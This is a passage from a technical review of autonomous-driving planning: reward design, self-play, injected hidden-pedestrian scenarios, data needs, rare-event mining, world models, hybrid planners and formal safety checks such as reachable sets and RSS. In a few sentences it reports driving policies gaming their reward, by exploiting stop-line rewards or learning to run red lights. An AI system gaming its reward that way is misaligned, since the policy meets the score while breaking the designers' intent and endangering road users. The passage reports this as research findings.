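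A rough calculation suggests that it might not. This reward has no explicit penalty for delay, so only the discount penalizes it. On a 1.5 km route, with ten decisions per second and a discount of 0.99 per decision, a car at 25 mph earns about 0.075 points per decision, and its discounted future rewards add up to about 7.5 points. A collision loses those points and one more, for a total of 8.5. Slowing to 17.6 mph for 30 m loses about 0.7 points, so the policy would slow down only if the chance of a collision exceeded about 8%.

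A larger T would lower that threshold, but Jaeger and colleagues warn that if T is too large, the policy's frequent crashes early in training will discourage it from driving at all. Discounting had a similar side effect in GIGAFLOW, where the researchers limited red lights to 10 s so that policies would not learn to run them to reach their destinations sooner.

### Road users who are too polite

A policy that trains only with copies of itself can come to depend on their cooperation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from GIGAFLOW. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in the team's own scenarios. They fell short of GIGAFLOW in outside benchmarks, probably partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic-light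 stop lines.

Self-play can also produce conventions that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) counters this by rewarding actions that are likely under a separate model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead adds a small amount of recorded human driving. For policies trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recordings reduced the at-fault collision rate in IDM traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Self-play on 10,000 maps with no human data reached 3.2%, so a wider variety of roads had a larger effect than the human data.

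Neither remedy necessarily produces simulated pedestrians who step out without looking. The trucking company PlusAI (2026) uses self-play to rehearse failed negotiations between drivers and adds a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory for collisions.

### Inserting hidden pedestrians into real scenes

Engineers can also put the missing event into the simulator. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 140 scenes in 3D from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who emerges from behind it. Each scenario had a control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

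Like reinforcement learning, their method repeatedly tests a model in simulation and trains it on its failures, but the model learns by copying a rule-based expert's trajectories instead of from a reward. The expert slows to 4 m/s before it reaches the parked vehicle, whether or not a pedestrian is there. If one appears, the expert brakes after 0.5 s, waits for them to cross and drives on. After each round of training, the researchers generated more scenarios of the kinds the model still failed. With this approach, 75% of one model's plans were collision-free, compared with 69% when the researchers spread new scenarios evenly and used the same amount of training.

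They tested three models on 200 new pairs of scenarios, and measured caution and reaction separately:

- Anticipatory Deceleration is the share of plans that slow the car to 4.5 m/s or less in time, before the pedestrian is visible.
- Braking Response compares the plan made when the pedestrian first appears with the plan at the same moment in the control. It is the share of pairs in which the pedestrian makes the plan more than 1 m shorter.

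AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, and LAW is a planner without language. The table gives the results before training and after five rounds:

| Model | Collision-free plans | Anticipatory Deceleration | Braking Response | Progress in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% → 58% | 10% → 58% | 9% → 12% | 75% → 91% |
| ReCogDrive | 39% → 77% | 30% → 63% | 5% → 19% | 88% → 73% |
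| LAW | 97% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 4% → 55% | 11% → 87% |

The two vision-language-action models learned mainly to slow down in advance. Even after training, a visible pedestrian shortened their planned path by more than a metre in less than a fifth of cases. One metre is a lenient threshold, because a car at 4 m/s covers 16 m during a four-second plan. Slowing down in advance still helps greatly. In the worked example, a car already slowed to 4 m/s hits the person at 9 mph instead of 19 if it never brakes, and stops after about 2 m if it does.

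LAW began with almost no collisions because it barely moved, and it learned to react far better than the others. This may be because the researchers trained all of LAW but kept the image-processing parts of the other two models fixed. Another possible reason is that LAW receives no measurement of the car's speed, so it cannot simply continue at that speed. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

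When trained without the controls, ReCogDrive learned to brake indiscriminately. Its collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress with no pedestrian fell from 67% to 22%. Even with controls, the test captures only part of the delay that caution causes, because it counts braking as unnecessary only if the car is more than 1 m/s slower than the expert, which has itself slowed to 4 m/s. In the worked example, driving at 4 m/s for 30 m adds 4.8 s, over four times the delay from driving that distance at 17.6 mph.

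All these results come from plans made at fixed moments along the expert's path. When AutoVLA drove in simulation, the same training raised its pedestrian collision rate from 36% to 75%. The researchers then let each model drive and had the expert correct it, as in DAgger. Two rounds of this reduced AutoVLA's rate to 12% and ReCogDrive's to 5%.

Finally, they tested ReCogDrive in a real van, in an empty parking lot, with a child-sized dummy on a rope. They gave it no further training on real images of the test:

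| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages in the van | Van's median speed when the dummy appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 1 of 5 | 4.0 m/s |
| After training on fixed plans | 43% | 4 of 5 | 2.9 m/s |
| After further training while driving | 86% | 2 of 5 | 4.4 m/s |

The best version in simulation lost most of its advantage in the van. Each version had only five trials, and if the last two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in that direction about one time in four. But the last version also did worse on recorded images from the van, where 65% of its plans were collision-free, compared with 99% for the previous version and 78% for the original. Luo and colleagues suggest that the further training improved only the first half-second of each plan, because the simulator carried out only that part.

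No version brought the van to a complete stop. The model took about 0.8 s to produce each plan. A car at 25 mph travels 9 m in that time, so it would have hit the person in the worked example before the plan was ready.

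## How much data each approach needs

Luo and colleagues inserted their pedestrians by computer. Ordinary recordings would have given them very few, as a short calculation shows.

### How many people step out in a recording

Suppose a street has 40 gaps between stopped vehicles in every kilometre. On the ordinary street in the worked example, the chance that someone steps out of a given gap as the car passes is 1 in 100,000. A car then meets one such person every

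100,000 / 40 = 2,500 km.

nuPlan holds about 1,300 hours of driving. At 30 km/h that is 39,000 km, in which about 16 people step out. A team that wanted 1,000 examples would have to record 2.5 million km, or about 83,000 hours.

Some datasets are much larger. The dashcam dataset paper *CROWD* (2026) puts NVIDIA's open driving data at about 1,700 hours. NVIDIA used 3.1 million internal clips of 20 s each, or about 17,000 hours, for *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). Besnier, Cao and colleagues trained video models on footage from 28 countries for *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026). At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025).

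The table shows the same calculation for each approach. The assumed rate of people stepping out, 1 in 100,000, is probably too high, so the last column shows the result if they do so 100 times less often.

| Collection | Distance | People stepping out, at 1 in 100,000 per gap | At 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, 1,300 h | 39,000 km | 16 | 0.2 |
| NVIDIA's open data, 1,700 h | 51,000 km | 20 | 0.2 |
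| Footage used by Besnier and colleagues, 5,500 h | 165,000 km | 66 | 0.7 |
| NVIDIA's internal clips, 17,000 h | 520,000 km | 210 | 2 |
| Waymo's scaling study, 447,000 h | 9 million km | 3,600 | 36 |
| Waymo's driverless fleet | Over 320 million km | 130,000 | 1,300 |
| GIGAFLOW (simulated) | 1.6 billion km | None hidden | None hidden |

These counts are generous because they assume every kilometre is a street lined with stopped vehicles. The distances for the first four rows also assume a speed of 30 km/h.

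Recording location matters more than recording time. At school drop-off, the chance of someone stepping out is 1 in 1,000 at each gap, or once every 25 km on average, so 25,000 km would supply about 1,000 examples. But a policy trained on these examples might learn to slow down only near schools.

### What each approach uses the data for

A model-based planner needs data to fit and check its models of other people. A hand-written driver model such as the IDM has only five parameters to fit. A learned predictor needs more data, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 scenarios. The planner does not need examples of people stepping out from behind vans of every colour, because the geometry of sight lines and braking is the same for all of them. It needs engineers instead, and Waymo says that the specialised modules the industry first relied on, such as one for detecting pedestrians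 and another for traffic lights, become impossible to maintain at scale.

Imitation needs examples of every situation in which the policy must act well, including variations in light, weather and street layout. Some of these can come from observing how other road users move. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on such observations from Waymo's cars, then tested them on the cars' own movements. Training on ten observed miles was as useful as training on two to three miles of the car's own driving.

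Reinforcement learning uses simulated driving instead of recorded driving, but most simulators are built from recordings. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) took 335,000 starting scenes from nuPlan. The policy controlled the vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, so a pedestrian stepped into the road only if that pedestrian had done so in the recording.

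GIGAFLOW needed no recorded driving, and its maps were also entirely synthetic, according to *TerraZero* (2026). GIGAFLOW relied instead on its designers' assumptions, including the assumption that a car can observe people behind obstacles.

### What happens as the data grow

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing budget grows. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters to predict the movements of eight road users at once. For each computing budget C, they found the number of parameters N and of training examples D that gave the lowest error:

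N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

With ten times the computing budget, the best driving model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. At a given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The researchers suggest this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of data to cover the less common kinds.

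Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the models to follow a route and let them drive in simulation, where the number of failed scenarios also fell as the training budget grew. This need not conflict with the poor match between open-loop and closed-loop results that Wang and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues compared planners with different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of one design. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

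The definition of failure also limits what the result shows about hidden people. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. A policy could therefore fail for slowing beside stopped vehicles where the human had not. The method of choosing a plan also works against caution. At each step the policy drew 128 possible trajectories and, apart from an adjustment for progress, followed the one closest on average to all the others. If nine drivers in ten hold 25 mph, the chosen trajectory will almost always do the same.

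Experiments from 2026 disagree about when imitation stops improving:

- **Up to about 20,000 scenes:** Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found that a behaviour-cloning policy levelled off at this point. The scenes last 9 s each, so that is only 50 hours of driving. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had nearly stopped improving by 10,000 scenes, with far fewer collisions.
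- **No limit yet for one design:** Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, compared two planners in CARLA. One that predicts a single answer improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset. Adding about 8,000 scenes raised its success rate from 55% to 73%, and it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

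The diffusion planner's result is encouraging, but every added scene contained a planned event, such as a merge or a crossing pedestrian. Such events are much less frequent in real recordings.

### Why more ordinary driving adds little

Doubling nuPlan would add 1,300 hours of mostly uneventful driving and 16 more examples of people stepping out. Going from 16 examples to 1,000 would take about 62 times as much data. If a team also followed the most efficient scaling method of Baniodeh and colleagues, it would need about 12,000 times as much computation, far beyond the range they tested.

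Average error is a poor sign of whether rare examples are missing. Besnier and colleagues repeatedly trained a video model on smaller and smaller parts of their footage, keeping the total number of training samples the same. Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the error only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. At the rate in the worked example, the full footage would include 66 people stepping out, and the 55 hours would probably include one or none. The model was fairly small, and it generates video but does not drive. The researchers expect larger models trained for longer to benefit more from new footage.

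Jeon and colleagues checked their driving policies for similar gaps by training a simple classifier to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from a policy's internal numbers. With more data, the policies became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but before near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Correcting the internal prediction generally made the policy's plan safer, so the policy could use the information if it was available in time.

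Choosing data carefully can save a lot of it. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide recordings into groups, for example by city. From small training runs, they estimate the gain from adding n clips of a group as

a(1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most that the group can contribute and τ sets how quickly its benefit runs out. After 3τ clips, 95% of the benefit is gone. The method always adds the next clip from the group that promises the largest gain. It matched training on the full dataset with 42% fewer clips, and beat other ways of selecting clips with up to 80% less data. But it measures gain by a driving score on a fixed set of test scenes. If nobody steps out in those scenes, clips of people stepping out will appear to be worth very little.

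### Searching recordings for rare events

Companies with large fleets can search their recordings for difficult situations, a process called mining. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo uses rules and a language model to find such situations in 11 categories, including pedestrians, cyclists and debris on the road. In one test on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of those, which left about 0.03% of the original distance.

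Smaller teams also select subsets of public data. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, kept 1,400 of about 10,000 labelled clips from NVIDIA's open data.

Mining saves training time and reviewers' time, but someone still has to drive the 6.4 million miles. It also finds only events that are detectable in the recorded data. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score clips from 1 to 10, and counts a clip as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed how the car drove. That rule would find a driver who slowed down because a van blocked the view but miss one who should have slowed down and did not, even though the second case is more useful for correcting a policy.

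Mined data does not reflect how often events happen on the road, so it needs the same reweighting as data from a simulator with extra pedestrians. To estimate the real frequency, a team must also count the gaps from which nobody emerged, which mining discards.

### Making examples instead of finding them

People can write the missing scenes by hand. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 kinds of rare situation from their own driving experience. They dropped those that their simulator could not show well, such as potholes and snow-covered roads, and built over 230 scenarios from the roughly 50 that remained. People who build scenarios this way can include as many hidden pedestrians as they want, but they will miss any danger they don't think of.

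Another method starts from dashcam recordings of real events. Dashcams capture many rare situations, but usually with a single camera, while a driving model may need six views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated the missing views. To test them, they trained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on different sets of data and had it drive in simulated rare situations. The original model collided in 59% of them. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen recordings reduced this to 11%, and adding rare events reduced it to zero, whether the extra views were real or generated. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 18 test scenes, so adding the rare events prevented two collisions. Most of the improvement came from the random recordings, perhaps because the original model was poorly adapted to the test.

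Added simulated scenes can also raise benchmark scores. In a comparison by Rowe and colleagues, adding them raised one planner's score from 48.3 to 54.7 on a test that starts from real recordings, and from 35.7 to 38.1 in a closed-loop simulator. The larger gain is less convincing because the trajectories in the added scenes were chosen for scoring well on that test's metric.

A generative world model is a network that produces the sensor data a car would receive and updates the data in response to the car's actions. Waymo built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The Waymo model produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, place other road users in the scene, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different action. Waymo's examples include a tornado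 and an elephant, which its fleet could hardly record often enough to be useful.

This could help greatly with the row of stopped vehicles. Engineers could take one real recording in which someone stepped out and replay it at 25 mph and 17.6 mph, in rain and at night, with a child or an adult. These replays would give a policy the variety that 16 recordings lack. However, Waymo's announcement does not report how much the model has improved its driving.

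A world model cannot establish how often people step out from behind vans. It will put a child behind every van if engineers ask for that. If they leave the choice to the model, the result will reflect its training videos, and people are more likely to share videos in which something happens. World models also still need a lot of recorded driving. For the model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA started with a general video model and trained it on more than 3 million driving clips.

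### Whether anything can replace driverless miles

Waymo says that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can replace fully autonomous miles. This is plausible because a safety driver who sees a child near the kerb may brake before the software has to respond, so the recording doesn't show what the software would have done. Other people may also behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel, and only driverless operation can show how.

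But Waymo has more driverless miles than anyone else, so it benefits from the claim. It also relies heavily on simulation, where it trains its driver by reinforcement learning. It reports millions of miles a week on the road, compared with tens of billions in simulation. Driverless miles also show only the results of how Waymo's cars already drive. If the cars slow down at every gap, their records give little evidence of what would happen at 25 mph.

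The evidence for self-play is strongest on driving skill. Rowe and colleagues first used self-play to train a policy that had full information about the scene. Copies of an image-based policy then drove together and were trained to act as the first policy would have in their place, as in DAgger. The image-based policy kept improving with more simulated driving, while one trained by behaviour cloning levelled off. In a separate simulator built from real camera images, the image-based policy scored 33.2 out of 100, against 18.6 for behaviour cloning. Self-play can produce any number of merges and near-misses between vehicles, but it cannot show how real pedestrians behave. Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that the image-based policy may be unable to match the fully informed one when something blocks the view.

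Explicit knowledge can also replace data. A network may need hundreds of examples to learn that parked vans can hide people, whereas an engineer can write that fact into the model. The model then needs only the probability that someone will appear. That probability is also hard to estimate, because such events are rare. In nuPlan's 39,000 km, the car would pass 1.56 million gaps and meet about 16 people. That count would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.7 in 100,000. The threshold for slowing down in the worked example, 1.1 in 100,000, falls inside that interval, so the data would not be enough to decide whether to slow down.

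The problem is worse if the designer wants a separate probability for each kind of street. With eight kinds, the 16 people average two per kind. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, nuPlan would most likely contain nobody stepping out, and the designer could conclude only that the chance is below about 2 in a million.

The chance that someone steps out from a gap can be estimated from data that would be useless for training a driving policy, because counting people does not require lidar or several camera views. *CROWD* lists a European study, UDRIVE, that recorded more than 88,000 hours of everyday driving in cars, trucks and powered two-wheelers. If the vehicles averaged 30 km/h and someone stepped out at 1 in 100,000 gaps, the recordings would include about 1,000 people stepping out, enough to estimate the average chance to within about 6%. Someone would still have to find those people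 in the video and count the gaps where nobody appeared.

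## Combining learned driving with explicit models and safety checks

A hybrid planner uses explicit models for what engineers can write down, such as braking distances, and learned parts for what they cannot. It usually combines them in one of four ways:

| Design | How information flows |
|---|---|
| Guided search | The planner searches over possible futures. At each branch, a network suggests which actions to try and estimates the reward that will follow. |
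| Proposals and scoring | A network proposes several trajectories. Hand-written rules score them, and the car follows the best one or a repaired version of it. |
| Switching | A rule-based planner and a learned planner each produce a plan, and a selector picks one. |
| Independent check | A learned planner drives. A separate part tests each plan against fixed limits and replaces any plan that fails. |

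### Guiding a search with a network

A search over every combination of steering and acceleration soon runs out of time. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *LeTS-Drive*, borrowed a remedy from the Go program AlphaGo. Their car drove through simulated crowds without knowing where each pedestrian was heading. They began with a simpler planner, which fixed a path and searched only over accelerations, and trained two networks on its driving. The policy network gives the probability π(a) that this planner would choose action a, and the value network estimates the total future reward. A new search over steering and acceleration together then tries the action with the largest

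u(b, a) + c π(a) √(N / (n + 1)).

Here u(b, a) is an upper bound on the value of the action, and N and n count earlier tries, as in POMCP. The bonus for rarely tried actions is now larger for actions that the network favours. The value network also saves time, because the search can use its estimate instead of exploring each branch to the end.

| Planner | Collisions | Reached goal within 2 minutes | Time to goal |
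|---|---|---|---|
| Search over steering and acceleration | 1.6% | 77.4% | 33.5 s |
| Search over acceleration only | 0.5% | 99.8% | 43.2 s |
| Policy network alone | 1.2% | 94.6% | 43.5 s |
| Search guided by both networks | 0.2% | 99.8% | 29.6 s |

The guided search reached the goal much faster than the planner used to train its networks. The gain in safety is less certain because the two lowest collision rates amount to roughly two and five collisions in about 1,000 drives per planner. The simulated pedestrians also followed the same model that the search used to predict their movements.

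*HyPlan* uses a network trained with PPO to decide where the planner's search can stop. The network estimates the value of each belief in the search tree ten times, each time with different random parts of the network switched off. The planner takes close agreement between the estimates as a sign of confidence and searches no deeper from that belief. The test scenes reproduce the most critical pedestrian crossings from a German accident study, some with a parked car hiding the pedestrian.

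| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Network alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

The network cut the average tree from 543 beliefs to 16. HyPlan had the fewest crashes, but it also drove the slowest, so some of the gain may come from lower speed alone.

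The confidence estimates need correcting against a separate set of scenes. HyPlan without this correction was the fastest version its developers tried, but also the least safe, because it stopped searching too early. The row of stopped vehicles could cause the same error. An empty lane beside parked vehicles is a familiar sight, so the network may give a high confidence estimate that it is safe, which could end the search before it reaches a future in which someone steps out.

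### Scoring what a network proposes

Le Large and colleagues describe how the rule-based planner PDM-Closed generates and scores 15 proposals. It combines five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane, and uses the IDM to turn each combination into a proposal. It then simulates each proposal, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

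A network can add proposals that the rules would never produce. For example, PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. In *SAH-Drive*, Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) added a diffusion model that can propose driving around an obstacle, and scored its trajectories by the same rules. The system doubles the number of proposals if the best one scores badly and halves it if the best one scores well. To restrain overly aggressive proposals, the system blends the best learned trajectory with the best rule-based one, giving much more weight to whichever scores higher. However, if one trajectory passes a van and the other stays behind it, the blended path may lead into the van's corner.

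Choosing the proposal with the highest score works well only if the score accounts for the danger. On a street with a 25 mph limit, PDM-Closed's target speeds are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 mph. At 15 mph the car could stop for the person in the worked example. Le Large and colleagues weight the time before a predicted collision at 7, progress at 5 and comfort at 2. With nobody in sight, and if progress counts in proportion to speed, 25 mph scores 1.00 and 15 mph scores 0.86, so the car rejects the safe proposal. To change the choice, engineers would have to include in the score a penalty for the expected harm of hitting a hidden person.

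### Switching between two planners

Fan and colleagues use PDM-Closed by default and switch to the diffusion model when it seems likely to do better. They grade each planner's best trajectory as excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one is poor, the car follows the other. If neither is poor, the choice depends on a running record of past scores. The diffusion model was in control 6.7% of the time in one ordinary intersection scene and 43.3% of the time in a scene with an illegally parked vehicle to overtake.

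Rule-based and learned planners tend to make opposite mistakes. PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, copes better with jaywalkers but gets stuck behind parked vehicles. An earlier diffusion planner overtook more readily but hit pedestrians who appeared suddenly. A selector can combine their strengths only if it detects the danger in time, and to pass a double-parked van with someone behind it, the car must be willing to overtake while staying ready to stop.

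When both trajectories are poor, SAH-Drive chooses the learned planner so that it can look for a way out. That suits a car stuck behind a van but not one that is about to hit somebody. Le Large and colleagues' system, Mosaic, makes an emergency stop instead. It works in three steps:

1. PDM-Closed and a learned planner, FlowDrive\*, each propose a trajectory.
2. A shared check rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep a constant velocity.
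3. The car follows the higher-scoring trajectory that remains. If none does, it brakes at 8 m/s².

They tested the parts separately on 1,118 nuPlan scenes:

| Version | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 |
| FlowDrive\* with its original check | 25 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 |
| FlowDrive\* with the shared check | 15 |
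| Both planners with the shared check | 16 |

The check prevented the collisions, and adding a second planner had no clear effect on them. The second planner did improve the car's overall driving, partly because it usually had an acceptable plan when the other planner's plan failed the check. Both plans failed at only 0.12% of time steps.

The original checks braked at 4.05 m/s² and worked only below 5 m/s, so they would not have acted at 25 mph. The shared check works at every speed, but in the worked example it could react only once the person was visible, and the car would still hit them at about 18 mph.

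### Preparing for everyone who might be hidden

A worst-case bound limits the car's speed or path so that it stays safe however others move, within stated assumptions. Engineers calculate these bounds using reachable sets. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines a forward reachable set as every state that something can reach within a given time. A backward reachable set contains every state from which it can reach a given target.

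For a hidden pedestrian, *OA-MPC* (2022) starts the forward set at the edge of the occluded area and lets it grow at an assumed top speed. After s seconds, the car must keep out of everything within

v̄s + r

of that edge, where v̄ is the top speed and r allows for the size of the car and the person.

The result of the check can depend on the speed it assumes for a hidden person. Suppose that when the car is 6 m from the gap, the edge of the hidden area is 1 m to the side of its path. A car 4.5 m long has to travel 10.5 m to get clear, which takes 0.94 s at 25 mph. If the check assumes a person moves at no more than 1 m/s, the person can cover at most 0.94 m in that time, so the check approves 25 mph. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.25 m/s, the person covers 1.17 m, and the check rejects the same plan. To account for a running child, designers must assume a much higher speed.

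*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) applies set-based verification to hidden vehicles. The method places an imaginary vehicle at each edge of the car's view from which real traffic could come. Its speed can be anything from zero to 110% of the limit, so its reachable set covers every vehicle that might be there. The car may follow its intended plan for the next 0.1 s only if a fail-safe manoeuvre would still be available afterwards. If the planner cannot find such a plan, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre verified in the previous step.

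They tested this at a T-junction where a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 m from it. A car that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and then braked too late to avoid a collision on its own. A car that also considered the imaginary vehicles slowed in advance and stopped for the real one. If there had been no traffic, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

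Such a check can also sit behind any driver, including a neural network. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, built a filter that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and measures its margin h from the growing reachable sets. If the driver asks for command u₀, the filter picks the closest command u that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) falls to zero with h. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Each calculation takes milliseconds. Kim and colleagues prove that the car avoids every hidden road user whose movement the predicted sets cover, given a suitable backup manoeuvre and an accurate model of the car.

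Inaccurate models can cause collisions. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* tested the OA-MPC method in CARLA, where it collided in 6% to 18% of runs, depending on the starting position and speed. The paper attributes this to OA-MPC's model of the car's motion, which was not accurate enough.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed explicit limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). No car can rule out every crash, because others can always drive into it, so RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing one. It translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. One of its five basic rules is to be careful where visibility is limited.

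The best-known formula gives the minimum distance behind another car:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B), or zero if this is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| vᵣ, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | The most that the rear car may accelerate during its response time |
| b | The least that it brakes afterwards |
| B | The hardest that the front car may brake |

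The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the front car's. If both cars are travelling at 11.2 m/s, with ρ = 0.2 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 4.1 m. If the designers assume the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance rises to 11.9 m.

The proof is by induction. The cars cannot collide while the distance between them is at least d. Once it falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again. Because d leaves just enough room for this response, the rear car never hits the front one unless the front car brakes harder than B or reverses. The overview *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that these responses can make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel.

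Setting v_f = 0 turns the formula into a limit on the car's speed for an obstacle that suddenly appears. With 6 m of visible road and a = 0, the limit is 7.9 m/s, as in the worked example. If the car might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² during its response time, the limit falls to 7.5 m/s.

A worst-case bound of 7.9 m/s applies at every gap, however unlikely it is that anyone is there. Slowing for 30 m at each gap adds 1.1 s, so 40 gaps add about 45 s to a 107 s drive. An advantage of the bound is that it doesn't require knowing how often people step out, which could not be determined even from 39,000 km of recordings. With the earlier values of a 1 in 100,000 chance per gap that someone steps out and a penalty of 100,000 s per collision, the bound adds 45 s of delay and avoids an average of 40 s in collision penalties. With a more realistic collision penalty, the bound would be worth the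 delay even if people stepped out far less often.

### Accepting a small probability of collision

*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes a choice between reachable sets, which can guarantee safety but may make the car so cautious that it disrupts traffic, and probabilistic methods such as POMDPs, which account for risk but don't guarantee safety. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* proposes a compromise that guarantees the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − ε.

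The method first simulates many drives from each combination of position and speed, with pedestrians emerging at random. In these drives the car holds its speed unless it sees someone, then brakes. The share of drives without a collision in the next 10 s is the safety probability Ψ. While driving, the car must satisfy

dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2 [Ψ − (1 − ε)].

Suppose ε is 0.1, so Ψ should stay above 0.9. When Ψ is 0.95, it may fall by at most 0.01 per second, and when it is 0.85, it must rise by at least 0.01 per second. Since Ψ depends on position and speed, the condition becomes a simple limit on acceleration, which engineers can apply to both learned policies and conventional controllers.

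In one test, the car started 180 m from an occluded crossing at 2 m/s. The probabilistic method took 26.9 s and was safe in 98% of 50 runs. A "worst-case" controller, which braked whenever the estimated risk was above zero, took 55.5 s and was safe in every run. A cruise control that ignored hidden pedestrians also never collided, so this test was easy. In a harder test, the car started 120 m away at 6 m/s, and the cruise control collided in 26% of runs. The probabilistic method took 23.5 s and the worst-case controller took 31.4 s, and each collided in 2% of runs.

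A real car would need a far smaller ε. In 10 s at 25 mph, the car in the worked example passes about four gaps. Its chance of hitting someone is about 4 in 100,000 on the ordinary street and 4 in 1,000 at school drop-off. If the designers allow a risk of 1 in 10,000, the car holds its speed on the ordinary street and loses none of the 45 s, but slows down near the school. However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the simulation represents pedestrians. If people step out ten times as often as in the simulation, the true risk on the ordinary street is 4 in 10,000, four times the limit.

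### What the companies build, and why they disagree

Waymo trains its driver end to end but still represents objects explicitly and uses a separate layer to check each trajectory. The driver has a fast network that merges camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories. The separate layer then checks these trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws.

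Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The best argument for this approach is that a list of detected objects leaves out details, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. The list might omit a pair of feet visible under a van, but a network trained as a whole could learn to slow down for them.

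Waymo accepts much of this and wants data, "rather than brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant. But it objects that people cannot easily see how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision. Thirumalai also told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot refresh and try again.

Builders of end-to-end systems could argue that a safety layer can be added to any network, because all it needs from the network is the finished trajectory. Kim and colleagues' filter works this way. But the layer also needs its own information about where people are or might be, which explicit objects help provide. The dispute is therefore less about whether to train the driver end to end than about what engineers can inspect and check afterwards. Le Large and colleagues recorded 40 collisions without a check and 16 with one. This supports checking, though only in simulation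 and with planners that received the positions of other road users directly.

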